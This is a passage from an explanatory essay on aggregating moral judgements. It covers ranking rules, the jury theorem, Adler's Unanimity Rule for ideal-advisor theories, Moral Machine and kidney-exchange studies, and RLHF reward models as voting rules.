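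| Possible true ranking | Probability | Pairs wrong if the group says A, B, C | Pairs wrong if the group says B, C, A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | 0 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 0.3 | 2 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.3 | 3 | 1 |
| Expected distance | – | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The ranking A, B, C is the most likely to be exactly right, but B, C, A will be closer to the right ranking on average. *Aggregation of Rankings* reviews a similar approach in statistics, which picks the ranking with the lowest expected loss. For moral rankings, counting the pairs in the wrong order is a crude measure of loss. Putting a policy that causes deaths above one that wastes an afternoon is a worse mistake than reversing two nearly equal policies, but each counts as one reversed pair.

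Rabinowicz conjectured that, as competent and independent voters join a group, the ranking closest to the voters' own should get closer to the truth. He called this and his related suggestions "unproven and shaky", and hoped to settle some of them with the philosopher Stephan Hartmann. In the 2016 version of his argument, Rabinowicz still poses truth-tracking as a question. Hartmann later worked on the subject with other collaborators. In *Rank Aggregation and Belief Revision Dynamics*, Volzhanin, Hahn and colleagues compared how accurately different methods recovered a true ranking, and found that simple averaging or majority voting tends to beat distance-based methods in most common circumstances. This finding doesn't prove or refute the conjecture, but it weakens the epistemic case for choosing the closest ranking.

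### Should better judges have more votes?

Dietrich and List count anonymity, which requires treating all voters equally, among the conditions that are "hard to drop". But a town that only wants the truth should give more weight to residents who are more likely to find it. Suppose one resident has a 0.9 probability of being right and four others each have a 0.6 probability. With equal votes, the majority is right with probability 0.79, so they would do better to let the first resident decide alone. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 that the best rule for independent voters weights each vote by log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the voter's probability of being right. Under this rule, the first resident's vote would outweigh the votes of five people like the others, but not six.

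A majority vote among about forty independent residents, each right 60% of the time, is as reliable as one expert who is right 90% of the time. But if shared traditions limit the majority's reliability to 80%, adding more residents will never match the expert. Experts are therefore most valuable where ordinary people tend to make the same mistakes, provided that the experts haven't all learned the same mistakes from one another.

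John Stuart Mill proposed in 1861 to give educated people extra votes, using occupation and university degrees as rough signs of better judgement. It is far from clear that these are signs of better *moral* judgement. We can identify good weather forecasters by their records, but examiners would have to use their own moral views to mark a test of moral judgement. If the majority chose the experts, it would tend to choose people who shared its views, including its mistaken ones, and those mistakes would then carry the experts' authority.

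The same difficulty affects attempts to correct for bias. Suppose 60% of residents grade the manager's wrong too leniently, 20% get it right and 20% are too harsh. If the grades are ordered from most lenient to harshest, the median is too lenient, but the grade 70% of the way along is correct. But whoever chooses that rule must already know that the town is too lenient.

Some parts of moral competence are easier to check. The town can find out whether a resident knows the medical facts, applies her principles consistently, and has a personal stake in the result. It could reasonably ask the mother not to vote on a policy that decides whether her child gets a dose, just as a judge steps aside from a relative's trial. But these tests can't identify good values, since a bigot may pass all of them.

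If nobody can tell who the better judges are, the town has no reason to weight one vote above another. Equal votes can still work well when competence varies. According to Dietrich and List, if errors are independent, a huge group is almost certainly right even if its members are competent only on average. This is a respectable defence of anonymity, but it depends on not knowing who judges better, so it would fail once somebody found a reliable test of moral judgement. Many defenders of equal votes would keep them even then, because they think each resident is owed a say in the rules she has to live under.

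David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that expertise doesn't by itself give anyone authority over others. Nor does a majority's reliability. If the majority's verdict that the manager acted wrongly has a 98% chance of being correct, the visitor has an excellent reason to believe it. But the manager can believe it too and still ask what entitles the town to punish her.

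## Could aggregated judgements make something right?

Condorcet's jury theorem treats votes as evidence of a fact that exists whether or not anyone votes. Some philosophers think moral facts depend on people's attitudes. On their view, the manager's delay is wrong because people would disapprove of it if they thought about it under ideal conditions. A rule for combining people's views would then help determine what is right, as well as helping us find out.

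### Ideal advisors

The best-known version comes from the philosopher Roderick Firth, who proposed in 1952 that an act is right if any ideal observer would approve of it. This observer is an otherwise normal person who knows every non-moral fact, can imagine anything, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Peter Railton wrote in 1995 of what "we", meaning people in general, would disapprove of if we were fully informed and considered everyone's well-being impartially. Michael Smith, in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, held that people have a reason to do something in given circumstances if everyone, were they fully rational, would want it done in those circumstances. Moral reasons are one kind of reason in this sense.

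The town's actual vote cannot make the delay wrong under any of these theories, because the residents are neither fully informed nor unbiased. Their vote could still be evidence of what they would think if they were both.

Adler argues that such theories are appealing because they reconcile two facts about morality. People can be mistaken about what is right, but their moral beliefs tend to motivate them. Both make sense if moral facts are facts about what ideal advisors would prefer. I may not know what someone like me would want after calm and informed thought, but if I form a belief about it, that belief will probably influence me. Critics object that "rational" and "impartial" are evaluative words, so the theory assumes some of what it should explain. Adler replies that these words may refer to psychological states, much as "water" refers to H₂O, even if nobody can yet describe them exactly.

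If all the advisors agree, their shared ranking gives the moral facts. If they disagree, the theory needs an aggregation rule.

### Three problems of aggregation

Adler compares this problem with two more familiar ones. In interest aggregation, the inputs reflect how well off each person would be, and the result is a moral ranking of the options. With voting rules, the inputs are voters' rankings, whatever their motives, and the result is a group decision. He calls the third problem metaethical aggregation, because it concerns what moral facts are. Its inputs are the advisors' impartial preferences, and the result is the moral facts.

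He says "preferences" rather than "judgements" here because a judgement that A is morally better than B has to be about something. If the moral facts consisted in the advisors' judgements about the moral facts, there would be nothing for those judgements to be about. So the advisors favour options on impartial grounds, the rule turns their preferences into moral facts, and a judgement is true if it matches the result. Strictly speaking, then, aggregated *judgements* don't make anything right on this theory.

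### What the rule must do

Adler assumes that the advisors' rankings are transitive but may be incomplete. An advisor may find two options incomparable, meaning neither is better and they aren't equally good. The moral ranking may have such gaps too. The rule must cover every profile the advisors could have under ideal conditions, not just the one they would actually have. Adler compares the rule to a law of nature, which covers what would happen to a packet of salt in water even if nobody ever drops it in.

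He then sets five conditions:

| Condition | Requirement | Why an ideal-advisor theorist would accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak Pareto | If every advisor ranks A above B, A is morally better | The advisors' preferences make the facts, so the advisors can't all be wrong |
| Intermediate Pareto | If every advisor ranks A at least as high as B, A is morally at least as good | No advisor ranks B higher or finds the two incomparable |
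| Anonymity | Swapping the advisors' rankings changes nothing | There are no independent moral facts for some advisors to know better than others |
| Independence | The verdict on A and B depends only on how advisors rank those two | We ordinarily compare two options by looking at those two |
| Consistency across situations | If the advisors rank two sets of options in the same pattern, the moral rankings have the same pattern | Only the advisors' rankings matter, not what the options are |

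Weak Pareto would be much harder to defend on other theories, because all the advisors could be mistaken if moral facts depended on God's preferences or on no one's. Anonymity is also easier to defend here than it was for the jury theorem, where a reliable test of moral judgement would have justified giving some people more votes.

Adler doesn't assume strong Pareto, which would make A morally better than B if 100 advisors ranked A above B and 900 ranked them equal. The idea that the advisors' preferences determine the moral facts explains why unanimous agreement settles a question, but not why A should be better when some advisors prefer it and the rest are indifferent. Intermediate Pareto requires only that A be at least as good as B in this case.

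### One dissenter among 1,000

Adler proves that if there are more than two options and every profile is possible, only one rule satisfies weak and intermediate Pareto, anonymity and independence. Under this rule, which he calls the Unanimity Rule, A is morally at least as good as B if and only if every advisor ranks A at least as high as B.

| How 1,000 advisors rank A and B | Moral verdict |
|---|---|
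| All rank A above B | A is better |
| 100 rank A above B, 900 rank them equal | A is better |
| All rank them equal | They are equally good |
| 999 rank A above B, one ranks B above A | They are incomparable |
| 999 rank A above B, one finds them incomparable | They are incomparable |

To see why one dissenter has so much power, suppose instead that 999 votes to 1 were enough to make A at least as good as B. By anonymity, it doesn't matter who dissents. The same margin must also be enough for any other pair of options. For example, if everyone ranks C equal to B, intermediate Pareto makes them equally good, so A must also be at least as good as C. By independence, the same is true in any other profile where each person ranks A and C the same way as in this one.

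Now let the advisors have the three rankings from the medicine example:

| Advisors | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | B | C | A |
| Bob | C | A | B |
| The other 998 | A | B | C |

Everyone but Ann ranks A above B, and everyone but Bob ranks B above C. So A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C. By transitivity, A is at least as good as C. But only 998 advisors rank A above C, so 998 votes must be enough too. If one more advisor adopts Ann's ranking, the same argument shows that 997 are enough. We can repeat this until no votes are needed. A would then be at least as good as C even though all 1,000 advisors ranked C higher, which violates weak Pareto. A similar argument shows that Ann's vote alone can't make B at least as good as A, so A and B must be incomparable.

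The Unanimity Rule satisfies strong Pareto, although Adler never assumed that condition. This is a problem for anyone who agrees with Rabinowicz that A and B are equally good when most people judge them so. Intermediate Pareto could be replaced with a weaker condition, under which options are equally good if every advisor ranks them equal. This would allow A and B to be incomparable in the case of the 100 and the 900, but it still wouldn't allow them to be equally good. Rabinowicz would probably give up independence, which he already finds questionable.

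The theorist can't dismiss a lone dissenter as ignorant or biased, because ideal advisors are informed, rational and impartial by definition. Firth, Railton and Smith all count everyone as an advisor, so at least one dissenter is likely on almost any contested question.

### How the rule avoids Arrow's theorem

Arrow proved that no rule meets all his conditions, but the Unanimity Rule meets all of them except the requirement that the ranking be complete. In *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, Weymark (1984) found that if the collective ranking must be transitive but can have gaps, Arrow's other conditions, apart from the ban on dictators, give power to a single group, an oligarchy. If all its members rank A above B, so does society. If any two of them rank A and B in opposite ways, society leaves the two options unranked.

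A dictator is an oligarchy of one. Anonymity excludes every oligarchy except the whole population, which gives each person a veto. Weymark showed that anonymity and strong Pareto together leave only the rule that Adler later called the Unanimity Rule. Adler's proof builds on Weymark's, but it doesn't assume strong Pareto and allows the individual rankings to be incomplete as well.

Weymark saw a trade-off between sharing power widely and ranking as many options as possible. We could fill the gaps in the ranking by calling two options tied whenever advisors disagree about them, as Sen did with a related rule, but the ties would be inconsistent. Suppose A⁺ is a slight improvement on A. All 1,000 advisors rank A⁺ above A, and 999 of them rank both above B, but Ann ranks B above both. A⁺ and A would then both tie with B, even though A⁺ is better than A. Treating A and B as incomparable avoids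 the inconsistency, because a small improvement to one of two incomparable options needn't make it better than the other.

The gaps are less worrying for a voting rule, since a town can toss a coin when it can't rank its options. For a theory of moral facts, the gaps mean that neither side is right on many questions people care about.

### Would ideal advisors agree?

Dissent wouldn't matter if rational advisors had to agree, and Smith argued that they do. He thought that to justify a desire rationally, I need a justification that other people could also recognise as one. If you have the same information, reason equally well and still want something different, I can't claim to have such a justification.

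Adler replies that this works only if the justification can't refer to the person giving it. He imagines Sarah, who favours much higher taxes for the sake of equality, even if they greatly reduce total well-being. She has set aside her own position in society, and explains that equality fits the deepest values she and her parents have always held. Another advisor can understand her explanation without sharing her values. Economists and decision theorists usually require only that a rational person's preferences be consistent, and Sarah's are. Adler allows that rationality might require more than we realise, but he thinks it is also reasonable to deny that it does.

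Smith also pointed out that moral argument has often led people to agree. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, answers that much of this agreement came from factual mistakes, religious authority, a shared upbringing, or the weak position of those who might have objected. Smith would need cases in which people from radically different cultures came to agree because of true information and good arguments. The agreement would also have to include every possible rational agent, however different their starting points. If agreement among actual people were enough, Sobel remarks, it would be "as if we could make ourselves right by killing dissenters".

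That remark raises a difficulty for Adler's own model. He takes the advisors to be the people who actually exist and, for simplicity, ignores how our actions change who exists. But if Ann is the only person who ranks B above A, her death could make A morally better than B. A theorist could avoid this by including past or possible people among the advisors, but a larger group would probably contain more dissenters.

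In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) gives up his original argument and calls that earlier attempt "a failure". He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who carefully consider each other's premises. Shinger remains a utilitarian, while Shcanlon still bases morality on principles that people could agree to. We can't decide which of them is the ideal reasoner by asking whose premises are morally correct, because the agreement of ideal reasoners was supposed to establish what is morally correct.

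Smith now defends a more limited agreement, based on what it takes to be a good agent. An ideal agent reliably does what she has reason to do, but other people, or her own later self, could stop her from doing it. Smith argues that her success is most secure if all ideal agents want everyone to have the ability to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires, and also want not to interfere with anyone's use of that ability. He leaves open whether this is the best account of an ideal agent.

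Even if it is, his advisors could still disagree. In *The Ethics of Agency* (2025), Smith says his approach supports two moral principles that we have to weigh against each other. Suppose the town could take a dose from someone who has bought it and give it to a sicker neighbour, which would help one person and interfere with another. If ideal advisors can weigh help and interference differently, the Unanimity Rule makes taking the dose and leaving it incomparable. The shared desires would settle only cases where one option does better on both counts and the advisors have no other reason to disagree.

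In some of his writing, Smith suggested that there are no moral facts at all unless rational people would agree. Adler sees no reason to accept this. The Unanimity Rule gives moral facts wherever the advisors agree, even if they disagree about everything else. Sobel finds it absurd that he would have no reason to avoid pain just because rational people wanted different things.

### Can we rule out some disagreements?

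The theorem assumes that every profile is possible, which is often implausible. Adler gives the example of three options that differ only in how many babies are tortured (none, 10 or 100,000). It is hard to believe that any ideal advisor would rank the last one highest. But he finds it easier to believe that advisors could rank a physical injury, a loss of liberty, and pain in any order.

Majority rule can work if some profiles are excluded. Suppose the town is choosing between a small, medium and large budget for its clinic, and ideal advisors' rankings of these would always be single-peaked. With 1,001 advisors, majority rule then gives a consistent ranking and satisfies both Pareto conditions, anonymity and independence. If 600 advisors rank the large budget above the medium one and 401 do the reverse, the large budget is morally better than the medium one.

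Consistency across situations rules out this response. If advisors could rank the injury, the loss of liberty and the pain in any order, the Unanimity Rule must apply to those three harms. Some profile of rankings of the harms then has the same pattern as the advisors' rankings of the budgets. Since the same pattern must give the same moral ranking, the Unanimity Rule also applies to the budgets, and the large and medium ones are incomparable. Adler needs to assume only that for every set of options there is another set of the same size for which all profiles are possible.

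A theorist could reject the consistency condition and say that some questions need less agreement than others. But then the verdict on the budgets would depend on something besides the advisors' rankings, which contradicts the theory's central claim that only those rankings matter.

A more radical way out is to consider only the profile that the advisors would actually have. Independence would then have no effect, because it applies only to comparisons between verdicts on different profiles. But the theory would not cover what would have been right if the advisors' preferences had been different. Adler thinks a theorist has no reason to accept that gap, although someone who finds the Unanimity Rule intolerable might think the gap worth accepting to avoid the rule.

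### Letting other options matter

If we give up independence instead, we can use the Borda count, which satisfies the other conditions when the advisors' rankings are complete. One dissenter among 1,000 then makes almost no difference. But, as before, the order of two options can flip when advisors change only where they rank a third.

This is a familiar problem in elections, but it is harder to accept when the result is supposed to be a moral fact. Adler imagines a government choosing between a policy that makes people happier and one that gives them more liberty. He says it would be odd if the truth about which is better depended on whether the government was also considering a public health policy. Always ranking every possible option together would avoid this, but the Borda count needs a finite list to assign its points.

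Adler nevertheless thinks someone could reasonably reject independence. They might find it plausible at first, then see that it leads to the Unanimity Rule and decide that so much incomparability is worse than giving up independence. Adler also considers giving up consistency across situations and using numbers to represent the strength of advisors' preferences, but he doubts that there are any facts for those numbers to measure.

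### When planners assess welfare differently

A small field called extensive social choice studies a related problem, in which several planners each assess the options and a rule combines their assessments. Ordinary interest aggregation, by contrast, assumes a single way of assessing and comparing people's welfare. In Adler's description, each planner ranks distributions of welfare in her own way. For example, one might add up everyone's welfare, while another gives priority to the worst off. Adler's own framework is more general, because his advisors may care about things other than welfare.

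Much of the field concerns planners who disagree about how well off people are. According to *Valued Opinions or Opinionated Values* (1992), if people have different opinions about how one person's welfare compares with another's, one person's opinions must be dictatorial, even in the most favourable circumstances. In 2005 Ooghe and Lauwers showed that non-dictatorial rules are possible if the numbers planners assign to people's welfare are comparable in certain ways, or if the social ranking can be incomplete.

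Suppose two planners estimate the welfare of the same two patients under policies A and B:

| Planner | Welfare under A | Welfare under B |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 9 and 1 | 4 and 4 |
| 2 | 5 and 4 | 3 and 5 |
| Total of all estimates | 19 | 16 |
| Average estimate for the worse-off patient | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Adding all the estimates favours A, while averaging the planners' estimates for the worse-off patient favours B. Both results stay the same if a planner adds a constant to all her numbers, but both depend on the planners using units of the same size. If planner 2 used units a quarter as large, her numbers would be four times as big. The averages for the worse-off patient would then be 8.5 under A and 8 under B, so A would win under both rules.

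The planners may also be the people whose welfare is at stake. Kamaga (2006), in *Extensive social choice and the problem of paternalism*, considers what to do when one person thinks she knows better than another what is good for him. Suppose Bob puts his own welfare at 4 under policy A and 2 under policy B, while Ann puts his at 3 and 5, and all the other estimates are the same for both policies. Adding the estimates gives a tie, so Ann's opinion of Bob's life cancels out his own. Kamaga proposes rules that give people's opinions of their own lives more weight, or that ignore everyone else's opinions of them. He also shows that treating every such conflict as a tie, whatever the size of the differences, would make all options tie, even when everyone agrees that one is worse for everyone.

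Adler's advisors would have less to disagree about, because full information would settle any factual dispute about how Bob's life is going. They could still disagree about how much his welfare should count relative to Ann's. Bob has no special claim to be heard on that question, since every advisor has to set aside their own position.

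## What did the first systems built on people's moral choices do?

Starting in 2016, researchers collected ordinary people's answers to moral dilemmas and used them to work out how machines should act. Most of this work concerned self-driving cars and the software that matches kidney donors with patients.

In *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) warned early on that combining preferences alone "may lead to outcomes that do not follow any ethical principles". They proposed turning basic ethical rules into hard constraints that exclude some options entirely. Other rules could be broken if doing so did enough good. People's preferences could influence the decision but not override the principles. They recognised that fixed rules sometimes produce unacceptable results or don't cover the case at hand, and they did not settle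 which rules to adopt.

### The Moral Machine

The largest collection of moral choices came from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in June 2016. Visitors saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. It would kill somebody whether it stayed on course or swerved. Visitors answered "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking one of two pictures. Each session had 13 dilemmas, which varied nine factors, including the number of characters at risk, their age and sex, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

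By December 2017, 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made almost 40 million choices. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) found strong preferences for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than elderly ones. Respondents also showed weaker preferences for sparing women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people.

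Some of these results conflicted with rules for automated driving that an official German ethics commission had proposed in 2017. One rule put human life before animal life, as most respondents did, but another prohibited any distinction based on personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues advised governments that give children no special status to be ready to explain why, and to expect a backlash when a car sacrifices a child, but they didn't conclude that the commission was wrong.

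Preferences also varied between countries, which fell into three broad clusters. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in an "Eastern" cluster that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a mostly Latin American "Southern" cluster. Respondents in countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more strongly.

The sample was far from representative of the world's population. Anyone who found the website could take part. Only 27% of the 586,000 people who gave their details were women, and most users had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. One of the 130 countries compared had 448,125 respondents and another had only 101, so any pooled worldwide figure mostly reflects the places where the site was popular. When Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the population's sex, age, income and education,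 all but one of the effects kept their direction and order. That is reassuring about those four traits, but reweighting can't correct for other differences between people who visit a website about car crashes and people who don't.

### From clicks to a voting system

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18,254,285 Moral Machine choices from 1,303,778 people to build a system that could choose for a car. It works in four steps:

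1. People choose between pairs of options. The researchers describe each option with 23 features. Twenty of them count the characters of each type who would die, such as girls, male doctors or dogs. The other three record the total number, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.
2. The researchers fit a model to each person's choices. The model gives every feature a weight, and an option's score is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. If two options have equal scores, the person is equally likely to choose either. If one is ahead by 1, she chooses it 84% of the time, and if it is ahead by 2, 98% of the time.
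3. The researchers average everyone's weights to get a single model of the population.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, the system applies a voting rule to the rankings that the averaged model predicts.

Noothigattu and colleagues reserved the fourth step for dilemmas that neither engineering nor the law resolved. They hoped to add ethical principles later, which would bring the system closer to what Greene and colleagues wanted.

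They prove that the choice of voting rule hardly matters here. Option A "swap-dominates" option B if every ranking with A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B exchanged. A rule respects swap-dominance if, in such a case, it never selects B without also selecting A. This holds for every rule that treats voters equally, treats options equally, and never penalises an option for moving up in people's rankings. In the averaged model, the option with the highest score swap-dominates all the others. The Borda count, plurality voting and most other common rules therefore select it, at least as a joint winner, so the car only has to compare scores.

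This doesn't overcome the problem that Condorcet and Arrow found. In the medicine example, A doesn't swap-dominate B, because one person has the ranking B, C, A and nobody has A, C, B. None of the three policies swap-dominates another. The averaged model can't contain such a cycle, because it treats the population as one person with a single set of weights and some random variation, which removes the disagreement before the voting rule is applied.

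The model doesn't give everyone an equal say either. It assumes the same amount of random variation in everybody's choices, so people who choose more consistently get more weight. Suppose two people disagree about whether a car should spare its passenger or a pedestrian. One chooses the passenger 98% of the time, which the model treats as a lead of 2 for the passenger. The other chooses the pedestrian 84% of the time, which it treats as a lead of 1 for the pedestrian. The average favours the passenger by 0.5. Assuming equal variation is one answer to Adler's question about how to compare the units of different people's moral views, but it gives more weight to consistent people, who don't necessarily have stronger convictions or better judgement.

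To test the system, Noothigattu and colleagues used the individual models to simulate Borda votes on 3,000 test dilemmas. The averaged model picked the winner 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% of the time with ten. This accuracy measures agreement with the simulated votes, not moral correctness, so it could have been just as high if every respondent had been a bigot.

The figures don't show that the individual models were right, either. Each person had made about 14 choices, far too few to estimate 23 weights accurately. In a separate test with invented voters and ten features, models fitted to 30 choices per voter identified the group's true winner 84.3% of the time, rising to 92.4% with 100 choices. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't run this check on the Moral Machine data, because nobody knows how the 1.3 million people would have voted. Many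 of the errors may cancel out in the average, but the 98.2% figure doesn't show that they do.

### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied the averaging step. They imagined a population of two groups, with everyone in a group sharing the same weights, and asked how often the averaged result matches the minority's choice when the groups disagree.

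For example, suppose a town scores patients by the years of life they would gain and by how urgently they need treatment. Seventy per cent of residents care only about years, giving weights of (1, 0), and the other 30% care only about urgency, giving (0, 1). The average weights are (0.7, 0.3). If Paul would gain more years but Mary is the more urgent case, Mary gets the dose only if her lead in urgency is more than 7/3 times his lead in years. If every combination of differences between patients is equally likely, this happens in 25.8% of disputes, less than the minority's 30% share of the population.

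To get this figure, we can draw each set of weights as an arrow. The minority's share of victories is the angle between the average arrow and the majority's arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. Here it is 23.2° divided by 90°. The minority's share falls as the angle between the groups' arrows grows.

| Angle between the groups | Disputes won by a 30% minority |
|---:|---:|
| 60° | 28.3% |
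| 90° | 25.8% |
| 150° | 12.5% |

These figures assume that everyone is honest. The majority can do better by reporting weights of about (0.90, −0.43), as if urgency counted against a patient. The average weight on urgency is then 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1, or about zero, so only years count and the minority loses every dispute. The minority can't do better by exaggerating than by reporting honestly. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the two groups reach a stable pair of reports, the majority wins every dispute. If the groups are nearly opposed and similar in size, no stable pair exists.

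Whether this is unjust depends on what the minority is owed. A majority vote on each pair of patients would also give the minority nothing. Honest averaging gives the minority more than ordinary voting does, and strategic reporting only restores majority rule. If the town wants the correct answer, it has no reason to let each group win in proportion to its size. Proportionality makes more sense as a fair way for people to live with a disagreement they can't settle.

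Feffer and colleagues consider two other methods. The first takes the median of each weight, but the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. The second uses the weights of one randomly chosen person. This gives the minority its way 30% of the time and gives nobody a reason to lie, but economists have called such lotteries unattractive because they leave too much to chance.

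Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to lie because no real car's behaviour depended on their answers, but they would have had a reason if the system had been used on the roads.

### Giving principles a vote

Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, used the same data to decide how much weight to give different moral principles. They measured how often the choices of 51,122 people who had answered all 13 dilemmas fitted each of six principles. Under three of these, the car should save the most lives of any species, the most human lives, or the most years of human life. Under the others, it should sacrifice its passengers before pedestrians, sacrifice its passengers before pedestrians but otherwise avoid swerving, or save pedestrians who were crossing legally. They then gave each principle seats in an imaginary parliament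 of 100 members, in proportion to how well it fitted people's choices. In the Borda version, members scored each option 1, 0 or −1, and could give 0 when their principle didn't settle the matter.

It is hard to infer the principle behind a visitor's choice. Sacrificing one elderly passenger to save three children crossing legally is consistent with all six principles, so a visitor who chose it could have been following any of them. The researchers' assumptions about age also affected which choices fit a principle. They assumed that children were 10, elderly people were 60, and everyone would live to 85. One child then has 75 years left, the same as three elderly people combined, so the principle of saving the most years is neutral between them. If the researchers had assumed that elderly people were 70, the principle would have favored saving the child.

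On average, the Borda parliament seemed to respect more principles than one that used simple majorities or let the largest group decide. But Kuilman and colleagues did not claim it was better, because the results varied widely between dilemmas and depended on how they formulated the principles. They also left out virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express, because they couldn't turn it into a rule about crashes.

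### Ranking kidney patients

In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors trade donors. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used public opinion to decide between patients when an exchange couldn't help them all.

They began by asking 100 online workers what a kidney policy "morally ought" and "morally ought NOT" to take into account. Among the answers about what it ought to consider, 80 mentioned age, which the instructions had used as an example, 53 mentioned health-related behaviour and 44 mentioned general health. Another 289 workers then chose between the patients in each of the 28 possible pairs drawn from eight imaginary patients, who differed in age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (one drink a month or five a day), and whether they had skin cancer in remission.

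The researchers gave each patient a score such that patient *i* beats patient *j* with probability *p*ᵢ/(*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ).

| Age | Drinking | Skin cancer | Score |
|---:|---|---|---:|
| 30 | Rare | No | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | In remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Frequent | No | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | No | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | In remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | In remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | No | 0.011 |
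| 70 | Frequent | In remission | 0.003 |

According to these scores, people choose the first patient over the second about 81% of the time. Most people might agree on a choice that each of them finds close, so this figure doesn't mean that they think saving the first patient is four times as important.

Freedman and colleagues therefore used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest number of transplants possible and then, among the ways of achieving it, picks the one with the highest total score. The researchers themselves chose to limit the scores' role in this way, which is close to what Greene and colleagues had proposed, since no public preference for the young can reduce the number of transplants in any round of matching.

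In simulations of five years of matching, the standard algorithm matched about 62% of patients of every type. With the scores, patients of the highest-scoring type got a match nearly twice as often as those of the lowest-scoring type, though the overall rate stayed the same. Almost all of the change affected pairs whose blood types made them hard to match. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order made almost no difference, so in this setting the system needed only a ranking. Freedman and colleagues presented the work as a proof of concept and advised against using these scores in a real exchange without input from patients, donors and doctors.

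### Would people give the same answer tomorrow?

All these systems treated one set of answers as a person's moral view. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking people the same kidney questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They mixed six repeated pairs of patients in with dozens of others and changed the layout to make the repeats harder to recognise.

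In the larger of two studies, with 52 participants, people almost never changed their answers about the three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed. On the three pairs that divided the group, they departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. If these departures are random, someone who gives her usual answer 86% of the time will give different answers on two occasions about 24% of the time. Only five participants gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

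Carelessness doesn't seem to be the cause, since people took longer over their unusual answers to the divisive pairs than over their usual ones. They also changed their answers more often when the weights fitted to all their choices gave the two patients similar scores, which suggests they found these cases close. Some may have thought the patients equally deserving and picked either one because the form required a choice.

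A large survey can cancel out random lapses, but not if one side wavers more than the other. Suppose 55 of 100 residents usually favour A but choose it only 80% of the time, while the other 45 choose B 99% of the time. A single survey would give A about 44 votes on average, so the majority's usual view would lose. Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating hard questions before basing an important policy on the answers. Their samples were small and mostly American, and the participants had no personal stake in the choices.

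### Judgements, reactions or tastes?

The surveys asked for moral judgements about what a car should do or who should get a kidney, but they allowed only two answers, which can make a minority's view look like the public's. Suppose 90 of 100 visitors think that a person's sex is irrelevant and pick a side at random, while the other ten always save the woman. On average, 55 visitors save the woman and 45 save the man, so the public seems to prefer sparing women. This is Rabinowicz's complaint about strong Pareto, but here no voting rule can fix the problem, because the data don't record ties.

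People also answered quickly. In Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, the median time for a repeated question was six seconds. Freedman and colleagues' participants took an average of seven minutes to make 28 choices, or at most 15 seconds per choice. A quick answer can express a settled judgement, and the near-perfect consistency on easy cases suggests that many did. The answers to hard cases look more like reactions that could have been different on another day, and designers most need guidance on those cases.

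The tendency to spare athletes and executives is the most likely to reflect taste or prejudice, but a click can't show whether someone would defend their choice as a moral view. Freedman and colleagues partly addressed this problem by asking what a policy may consider before asking anyone to choose between patients. Most participants in their survey didn't consider race an acceptable factor, so the patient descriptions left it out. Moral Machine visitors had no such chance to object to including social status.

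People's answers can be worth knowing even if they only express tastes. Awad and colleagues point out that people won't buy self-driving cars, or tolerate them on the roads, if they find the cars' rules repugnant. This gives manufacturers a good reason to study public reactions, but it doesn't make those reactions right. To find out which answers people would stand by, researchers would have had to ask them for their reasons and confront them with other people's reasons, and none of these surveys did that.

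## What does training an AI on human comparisons aggregate?

Developers train chatbots on clicks much like those the Moral Machine collected, although no real car ever followed its answers. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps. Raters see a prompt with two outputs from a language model and pick the one they consider better. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each output a score that predicts these choices. The developers then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often, while keeping it close to the original.

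The method treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one true score. When raters hold different views, it still combines those views into one score, which makes it in effect a voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys recent work on which voting rule it is and what goes wrong with it.

### How the scores count votes

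Suppose a user asks a chatbot what to do about a colleague who has taken a little money from petty cash. Output A advises reporting the theft. Output B advises talking to the colleague first. Output C gives the same advice as B but is badly written. Of 100 raters, 60 rank the outputs A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. So a majority ranks A above both B and C.

The reward model usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which also produced the scores for kidney patients. It predicts that a rater choosing between two outputs with scores *r*₁ and *r*₂ will pick the first with probability 1/(1 + *e*^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

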